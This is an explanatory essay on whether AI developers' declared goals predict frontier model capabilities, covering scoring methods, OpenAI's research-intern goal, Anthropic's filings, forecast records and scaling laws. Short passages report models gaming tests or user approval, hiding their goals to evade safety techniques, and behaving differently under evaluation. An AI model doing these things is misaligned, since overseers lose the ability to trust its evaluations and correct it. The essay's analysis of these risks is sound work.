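# Can corporate intent predict what frontier AI systems will be able to do?

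## What counts as a company's intent, and how to score predictions made from it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at its time. Companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, announce what they want the models to be able to do, and several laws classify AI products by the use their maker declares. Relying on the maker's intent works well enough for most products, because they seldom have major abilities they weren't designed to have. General-purpose AI models sometimes do, which raises the question of how well a company's intent predicts what its models will be able to do.

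Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. The early definitions were written on the assumption that an AI system does the tasks its designers built and trained it to do, so the question of whether intent predicts capability hardly arose. Definitions began only around 2022 to mention "unintended purposes" and tasks for which nobody had specifically trained the system.

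### How developers make a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training in stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they feed this data to a neural network, which is made of simple, connected computing units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake, which for a language model means a poor guess at the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody has to tell the network to learn chemistry or chess, because it picks up whatever patterns improve its guesses.

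The company's intent shapes the model more directly in post-training. Developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Teams alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Bengio and colleagues add that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. If anything, this should give intent more influence than it had when most progress came from making models bigger.

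Finally, developers build tools around the model, such as a chat window, web access, filters, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such tools. The difference matters because new tools can extend what a model can do without further training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that evidence from one configuration may settle little about another. Here, "capability" or "ability" therefore means what a model can do when used in some feasible way, whether or not it usually does so.

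Researchers mostly use benchmarks to test whether a model has an ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems where the model earns a point each time its code passes the tests. Without a benchmark or something like it, it is hard to say when a goal was met.

### Four things that intent can mean

| Meaning | Definition | Where to find it | What outsiders can see |
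|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | What a company publicly says it wants its AI to be able to do | Mission statements, product launches, dated targets, securities filings | All of it |
| Training target | What the training data and rewards in fact push the model to do well | Datasets, reward rules, internal experiment records | Fragments, in technical reports |
| Private expectation | What the company's staff think coming models will be able to do | Internal forecasts and risk reports | Hints, in safety frameworks and securities filings |
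| Permitted use | What the company's terms allow customers to do with the model | Usage policies, customer contracts | The public policies, and few of the contracts |

Stated goals vary widely in how much they commit a company to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. No list of AI abilities could show whether the company had met that goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads a more specific goal from later in the filing, "closing the loop" (AI that improves AI), as the core of the business plan. This goal names an ability, but it would be much easier to score if it had a date.

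The training target can diverge from the stated goal because developers can reward only what they can measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, includes models that won a user's approval or passed a test without achieving the task's purpose. A company that wants reliable software but rewards passing tests has, strictly speaking, trained for passing tests. Outsiders can rarely check how far the target has diverged from the goal. Bengio and colleagues write that some developers are very open about their methods, but that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, and least of all about models used only internally.

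Companies normally keep their expectations private, but Anthropic's preparations to sell shares in autumn 2026 gave outsiders a glimpse of its own. Like several of its competitors, Anthropic has a safety framework, a published plan for handling dangerous abilities. The plan includes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's own rules call for extra safeguards. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline pace and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

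*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on November 2 that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the versions of the filing and points out that Anthropic did not name the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date. Investors therefore learned that Anthropic had this expectation, but not enough about it to score it later.

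METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw far more but could pass on little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the public version could not have known whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant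 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Permitted use is the easiest of the four to look up and the weakest guide to ability. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That dispute was about permission, and a contract that forbids surveillance doesn't change how good a model is at it. A company also has little reason to forbid what its models could never do. The EU AI Act's "intended purpose", the use that a provider specifies in its documents and marketing, is closer to permitted use than to a forecast of ability.

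### Aimed at, foreseen, wanted

People who call an ability "unintended" may mean that the company didn't aim for it (by announcing it or training for it), that nobody foresaw it, or that the company didn't want it.

The answers differ more often than the single word "intent" suggests. Hacking is the usual example of an ability that nobody planned and many foresaw. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute had been tracking the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and had watched them improve quickly. Anthropic's filing includes an ability that is also plainly unwanted. Nolan reports that the company warned investors that newer models can more easily get round certain safety techniques, for instance by hiding their goals.

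Anthropic has told investors that it expects AI to speed up AI research, and it is also aiming for this if Mowshowitz reads its business plan correctly. It is harder to say whether the company wants it, because on September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI world to slow the pace at which it improves its models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

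Companies also pursue goals they do not expect to reach. A research team may spend a year on a project that its own members give a one-in-five chance of success. A stated goal is therefore not a forecast, and treating it as one will make some sensible research programmes look like bad predictions.

From here on, an unplanned ability means one that was neither a stated goal nor a training target before it appeared, even if somebody foresaw it. Researchers often call such abilities "emergent", but that word is too broad. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates claims that an ability improves sharply as models or their training data grow, claims that a model can do something its developers did not specifically train it for, and claims that it has formed an internal picture of the world. The second kind of claim is about the developer's plans. Sharp improvement makes an ability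 hard to forecast, but an ability nobody trained for can also improve gradually and visibly over years.

Deciding that nobody trained for an ability also takes care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the possibility that a task is absent from the explicit training objective but closely resembles material in the pretraining data. A workable rule is to go by what the developer chose. Chemistry is a training target if a company deliberately adds many chemistry textbooks to the data to improve the model's chemistry, but not if the chemistry was just part of the internet data it collected.

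### Precision and recall

Scoring intent means comparing the list of goals a company declared with the list of notable abilities that appeared. Two fractions describe the overlap.

*Precision* = declared goals that arrived on time ÷ all declared goals

*Recall* = notable abilities that were on the declared list ÷ all notable abilities that appeared

Suppose a hypothetical company lists 10 goals for the next two years and achieves 6 of them on time. Over the same period, its models show 15 notable abilities, including the 6 from its list. Precision is the share of its declared goals that it achieved on time, which is 6/10, or 60%. Recall is the share of the notable abilities that it had declared as goals, which is 6/15, or 40%.

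An investor deciding whether to believe the product plan should look at precision. A regulator worried about surprises needs recall, because precision doesn't count the nine abilities that were never on the list. Precision would be 100% if the company delivered all ten of its goals, even if thirty undeclared abilities also appeared.

A company can easily inflate either precision or recall at the expense of the other. If the invented company had announced only the three goals it was surest of, and met them, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 20% (3 of 15). If it had announced 40 goals, including 12 of the 15 abilities that appeared, its recall would have risen to 80% and its precision fallen to 30%. A company that promises AI able to do everything has in a sense declared every ability in advance, but its promise gives nobody useful warning of any particular one.

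The same arithmetic works for the other meanings of intent. A company's safety framework commits it to test for certain fields of dangerous ability, such as cybersecurity, which are called tracked categories. Suppose that 5 of the 9 undeclared abilities fell within these categories. Someone who read the framework as well as the announcements would have had some warning of 11 of the 15 abilities, or 73%. The warning from the framework would have been vaguer, since "cybersecurity" covers everything from guessing passwords to breaking into a power grid.

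These scores depend on how the scorer counts abilities, since "writes software" could be one ability or twenty. They also depend on the time window. A goal met four months after a two-year window closes is a miss, but it would be a hit if the window were three years. Recall gives every ability equal weight, although one undeclared ability to do serious damage may matter more to a regulator than the other fourteen together. The fractions can still be useful, but the scorer has to settle these choices before looking at the results.

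### The forecast that intent has to beat

The natural baseline for predictions made from a company's declared intent is a forecast that extrapolates from past progress. A baseline is needed because six correct predictions out of ten is less impressive if anyone could have guessed most of those six.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software benchmark tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which is a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, per year. A forecaster who knew at the start of 2025 that agents could complete tasks that take a human programmer nearly ten minutes would have predicted roughly half-hour tasks for the start of 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that agents did reach half an hour on some tasks, up from under ten minutes a year before. These figures are rounded, so the example illustrates the method more than it tests it.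 If a company had declared "half-hour tasks by early 2026" as its goal, the prediction would have been correct but would have added nothing to the trend forecast, so intent should get credit only for correct predictions that the trend missed.

Trend lines need a series of past measurements, so they miss any ability that nobody has thought to measure. They are also better at forecasting general progress than particular skills. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its average error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts the broad improvement that researchers expect from these laws with some specific abilities that surprise even the designers.

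The rate of progress can also change. Chan and Huamani report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Extrapolating from the older data would have underestimated this progress. Inside knowledge should give better predictions in such cases, but Anthropic's own statements cast doubt on this. In October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner found that a week later it added that this had already occurred.

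### Biases in the record

Estimating recall from famous cases counts too many undeclared abilities and makes intent look like a worse guide than it is, because surprises make good stories and are more likely to be collected. *AI Finds A Way* gathers such surprises, openly presented as anecdotes, but nobody compiles the cases in which a model did what its makers had said it would.

Precision has the opposite problem and tends to look too high. Companies publicize the goals they meet and seldom mention the ones they drop, so failures fade from the record unless somebody kept the original list. A company can also reinterpret a failed promise by saying later that the product it shipped was what it had meant all along. It can also claim that an unplanned success was part of the plan, which inflates recall too.

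Companies revise even formal documents. On November 10, Anthropic removed from its filing the sentence that said it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the new determination in the company's newsroom. Zinner could spot the change because successive versions of a securities filing remain public, whereas interviews and product pages often have no such public record of changes.

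Some abilities never enter the count. Companies use models internally that outsiders do not see, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Missing abilities shrink the denominator of recall, which makes intent look like a better predictor than it is. This bias runs opposite to the one from famous surprises, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. The best protection is to save the company's list with its date before the model exists, write down what would count as arrival, and run the same search for new abilities on every model, including those that made no news.

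## When companies announce a goal: how often it is met, and how late

Companies usually train models for a particular ability in a loop. A team chooses something it can measure, such as the share of bug reports a model can fix. It collects examples of good work or builds practice tasks, preferably ones with an automatic check. The team uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing the check, then measures the new version on tasks kept out of training. Then it builds harder tasks and starts again. Announcing a goal can affect a model only indirectly, by determining which of these loops get people and computing power.

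Coding suits the loop unusually well. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python software projects. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Anthropic often lists this benchmark first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise the score. The best score was 72% around the end of 2024 and 81% a year later.

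The loop works badly when nobody can check success quickly. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a research team chose the right direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models and included more tasks that are hard to check quickly. One task was to design new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

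The loop can also succeed on the test without producing a model that can do the job, because the job includes work the test doesn't cover. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long people need for it) that a model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared a horizon estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google about the tasks their employees give to AI. For September 1, 2026, the benchmark-based horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

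That comparison is rough, because Naam reconstructed the benchmark figure from a general index of model ability, and because METR uses tasks that people have completed, whereas employees sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible. Even if these differences explained a factor of ten, a factor of 13 would remain. A company can honestly report that it hit its benchmark target while its staff still have to split their work into small pieces.

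### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream on October 28, 2025, that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, 2025). Harvey took "researcher" to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects on its own (*Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025).

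OpenAI seems to have put resources behind this goal. Drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) said in the spring that the company had refocused its whole research operation on it. The article described the intern as a system that would autonomously run experiments, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries.

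On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building a research intern. It defined this as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". It also reported strong progress towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Much of the evidence in that post concerned how heavily OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each day a person worked, with many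 running in parallel.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure counts the agents' running time, whether or not they discover or improve anything, so it doesn't mean research is going three times faster. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours fixing it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reads the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, which is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace.

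OpenAI's data on success are more useful. Between January and July, agents completed a growing share of the tasks that researchers gave them, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and OpenAI wrote that people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Another sign of change was that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

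In November OpenAI published new figures for tasks that agents finished with no human help at all, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises:

| Task | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
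| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the doubling doesn't measure a change in ability alone. People tend to learn which requests work and stop making the others, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same. They may also hand over harder work, which would lower the rate.

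### Did OpenAI meet the goal?

The company probably met its goal by its own definition. The definition uses the word "can", sets no success rate and allows for human direction, so it covers an agent that completes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone and others after a hint. The "few days" part is harder to count as met, because the longest tasks in the November figures would take a person eight hours, or one working day, and agents completed about a third of those unaided. The spring description would be harder still to meet, because it requires running experiments autonomously and the agents needed help with most of the longer tasks they completed.

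Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged its own success. The news reports of October 2025 gave a date and a job title, but the title is vague because interns do anything from fetching data to writing papers. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify whether its agents had succeeded, and counted only the tasks for which it could find a clear outcome. Such tasks are presumably easier to check, and therefore the ones on which reinforcement learning works best.

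In OpenAI's favour, it published its headline figure of 3.1 alongside several figures that make the achievement look smaller, including the rate of human intervention. It called its measurements preliminary and said the law should require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track how far AI is automating AI research.

Independent testing could settle much of this. Someone independent would have to decide before the deadline which tasks and what success rate count as intern-level. The tasks would come from real research projects, including ones whose outcome is hard to check. Human interns would do the same tasks under the same supervision, and graders would score the work without knowing who had done it. METR's test-design exercise is a small example of this approach, and the models did poorly on it. OpenAI could reply, however, that designing a useful new test is not a "well-defined"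 task.

Independent evaluators would also need access to internal models and data. METR had such access for its assessment of Anthropic, and it kept the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. But access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which could mean anything from a modest improvement to a transformation.

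Most of OpenAI's prediction about the intern could have been made without its announcement. Newsroom America reports that the tasks in METR's original measurements doubled in length every four months. If that trend held for the eleven months from October 2025 to September 2026, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(11/4), or about 6.7. An outsider extrapolating the trend would have expected agents to take on much longer research tasks by the deadline. OpenAI's announcement added the specific job and the month.

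### Predictions that missed their date

In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives this prediction four out of ten and calls it early rather than wrong. Some companies were using agents by the end of 2025, but about three quarters were still struggling to take AI beyond trial projects, according to Gartner figures cited in the scorecard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss.

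Altman's sentence can hardly be wrong if read literally, because he wrote only that these things "may" happen. As most readers will have understood it, the first half came true but the second did not. The second half is also a poor test of what models can do, because whether a company's output changes depends on its managers, software and customers as well as on the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less guarded. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The 90% prediction was therefore due by September 2025, and Amodei did not limit it to one company. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that the prediction quietly became one about code "at Anthropic" once the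 time was up. The narrower claim is still interesting, since Anthropic employs skilled programmers, but it is a different claim, because Anthropic's engineers are among the keenest users of AI and most programmers work for banks, shops, hospitals and governments that adopt new tools more slowly.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger also counts this prediction as missed. Intelligibberish notes that Musk has been pushing such dates back by a year every January. A forecaster who does that will eventually be right, but that success will not be evidence of how good the earlier forecasts were.

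By mid-August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve predictions and found that one had come true. It predicted that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in 2025 with 35 points out of 42. One success in five predictions is a precision of 20%, but the sample is so small that the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from under 1% to over 70%. The site also selects high-profile predictions, and one of the four misses is a forecast about radiologists by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which was not a product announcement.

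In a larger sample, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. These forecasters also graded themselves, but they had set out to write predictions that could fail. A company that met about half of its one-year goals would be doing roughly as well as people who study the field to make predictions.

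### Most people expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts and came to a more favourable view of AI company leaders than a list of their missed predictions would suggest. Todd compared the leaders with AI experts, the general public, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and Todd's own earlier forecasts. The forecasts covered mathematics and coding benchmarks, METR's time horizon, the use of AI at work, company revenue and effects on the economy.

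Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models scored 94% by September.

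The largest error concerned unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward) was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. Even OpenAI, in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), expected AI to be capable of only very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

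For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and Todd found that they overshot only a little. A reader who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 13 to 17 months.

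AI Forecast Ledger and Todd can both be right, because they measure different things. The ledger records whether an event happened by its deadline, so an ability that arrives three months late counts the same as one that never arrives. Todd's rule measures the delay. If a leader promises ten abilities within six months and all ten arrive after a year, precision is 0% with a six-month window and 100% with an 18-month one. An investor with a loan to repay may need the six-month figure, while a regulator deciding when to start writing rules should look at the 18-month figure.

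The others were too slow, Todd writes, because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so cautious forecasters predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Todd also admits misreading low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial but reflects about as much underlying progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

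Even forecasters who knew all this could underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who published predictions for the year in mid-January and by early March thought the one about software tasks was clearly too conservative.

None of this proves that company leaders have special insight. They may have predicted well because they had seen unreleased models and internal results. But someone who always says "soon" would also seem right while progress is accelerating, until the next lull, and 18 months of fast progress can't separate the two explanations. Treating leaders as a group also combines OpenAI's cautious remark about small discoveries with Musk's claim about superhuman intelligence.

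The leaders' predictions were less accurate about the economy than about the technology. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The leaders' economic predictions include Altman's about company output and Amodei's that half of entry-level jobs would disappear. Intelligibberish rates Amodei's as unlikely to come true.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

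Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 shows what outsiders could predict when asked a precise question. It covers a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, in which 421 people forecast the best end-of-year scores on several benchmarks. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of the public.

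| Benchmark | What models have to do | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems in Python software | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Solve tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Carry out simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
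| FrontierMath | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI reasoning model whose results came out around the time of the survey. The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified. It was too low by about 13 points for OSWorld and 20 points for Cybench.

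Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and offered two reasons for the error on Cybench. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend and wrote mainly that the benchmark seemed hard. Others expected companies not to report high scores, to avoid the scrutiny that might follow if a model seemed dangerously good at hacking.

The second reason is a prediction from corporate motives. Some forecasters reasoned similarly about SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores would rise especially fast because so many companies were trying to raise them. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench, which they supposed companies would rather not discuss. Two benchmarks can't establish a rule, and Epoch AI thinks the SWE-bench error may have been partly chance. Still, a forecaster who ignored companies' motives and extrapolated from past scores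 might have done better on Cybench.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings under its safety framework. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. On weapons, many respondents had correctly doubted that models would invent new threats, but they had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Combined revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion, nearly double the forecast of $16 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI.

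High scores on these benchmarks do not translate directly into useful work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Passing the human expert level on RE-Bench in 2025 therefore did not mean that AI could do an expert's job. OpenAI's figures for research tasks a year later support this.

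### Forecasts, goals and sales pitches

Company leaders often state both forecasts and company goals, but the two are different. Amodei's statement about 90% of code was a forecast about programmers worldwide, an outcome no company could train a model for. OpenAI's research intern was a goal, since the company set a date for it and reorganised its research department to pursue it. Counting a forecast about the economy as a failed goal makes corporate intent look like a worse predictor of AI capability than it is.

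Some critics doubt that these statements are sincere forecasts. Intelligibberish calls them marketing that generates headlines and drives investment. The timing of an announcement can support this view. Bellan notes that OpenAI announced its research intern goal on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. Early target dates also help with hiring, because ambitious researchers would rather join a company that expects to automate science in two years than one that hopes to do so eventually.

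These motives give a reason to expect dates that are too early, which matches what Todd found. The dates still have some value, because a confident announcement can attract money for computing power and staff to do the research, which help to bring about what it predicts. Some company statements also argue for slower progress. On the weekend when OpenAI declared its intern a success, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the dangers of faster AI progress and called on companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

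This evidence suggests that precision is fairly high when a company names a technical ability that it can test automatically and commits its own researchers and computing power to it. Such an ability will probably arrive, though perhaps a year late. Precision is much lower for promises about whole professions or about machines that are smarter than everyone. The evidence doesn't support a single percentage, because few cases are settled and the people who collected them favored famous ones.

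This record can't be used to measure recall, the share of new capabilities that companies announced in advance, because every list in it begins with something that somebody had announced or thought to ask about. In the summer of 2026, for example, while OpenAI was measuring its research intern, it also found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. On August 7 it restricted work on the model to more secure computing environments. Someone who judged OpenAI only by the goal it announced in October 2025 would have recorded in September that the goal was met, but would not have recorded the possible advance in cyber capabilities.

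## Why broad training produces abilities nobody asked for

A company that tries to build an automated research intern may also end up with a model that is good at hacking, because the company's goals explain only part of what the model learns. Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token (a word or part of one), but the training text covers nearly every subject people write about, so almost any skill will improve some of the model's predictions.

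Suppose a page in the training data reads "The train left at 14:50 and arrived 85 minutes later, at". A network that can add will put most of its probability on 16:15, while one that has learned only that a time usually comes next will spread its probability over hundreds of times. Similarly, a chess commentary is easier to predict for a network that can follow the game, and the end of a detective story is easier for one that has kept track of who knows what. Training rewards all these skills, whether or not the company wants its model to have them.

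*Large Language Models and Emergence* lists grammar, writing code, imitating any style and recalling facts among the abilities that surprised many people by emerging from next-word prediction. Training rewarded all of these abilities, so in a loose sense they were targets, but developers choose pretraining data too coarsely to have picked the skills one by one. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on web pages linked on Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. The resulting dataset had 20.3 million documents and about 16 billion words, and Reddit users' choices determined how much arithmetic or law it contained.

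### The scaling law

Developers track a model's progress in pretraining with a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the model assigned that token 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 1% the loss is 4.6, and at 100% it is zero. Researchers average this over a large amount of text the model has not seen.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of the connections). They found that the loss falls as a power of the computing power used for training, as long as the size of the model and the amount of data suit the budget:

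L(C) ≈ (C₀/C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the researchers cut text into tokens. The exponent α was about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the computing power cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

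These returns were reliable, though they look poor. The trend held while computing power grew more than a millionfold, and the shape of the network made little difference. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell roughly in step with the loss on the kind of web pages used in training. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, since the loss can't reach zero, but they saw no sign of it. Bengio and colleagues stress that such laws are observed regularities with no mathematical guarantee, and that they don't predict commercial value. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvement was in line with the scaling laws.

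The law also doesn't predict which skills a model will gain. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Cutting the loss by 11% raises this to about 7%. That improvement could come from better spelling, more factual knowledge, some grasp of chemistry, or a little of each.

An important skill can appear without visibly changing the loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the loss on these tokens drops from 5 to 0.5. The probability that the model assigns to the right answer rises from under 1% to about 61%. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 4.5/100,000, or 0.000045, which is too small to notice on a chart.

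### Smooth on average, abrupt in particular

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, built a general thesis on this contrast. They worked at Anthropic, and several of them, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had helped to discover the scaling law. They made four claims about large models:

- General performance improves predictably when developers increase the model's size, data and computing power together.
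- Performance on a specific task can nevertheless change abruptly and without warning.
- Users can give the model any input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask about them.
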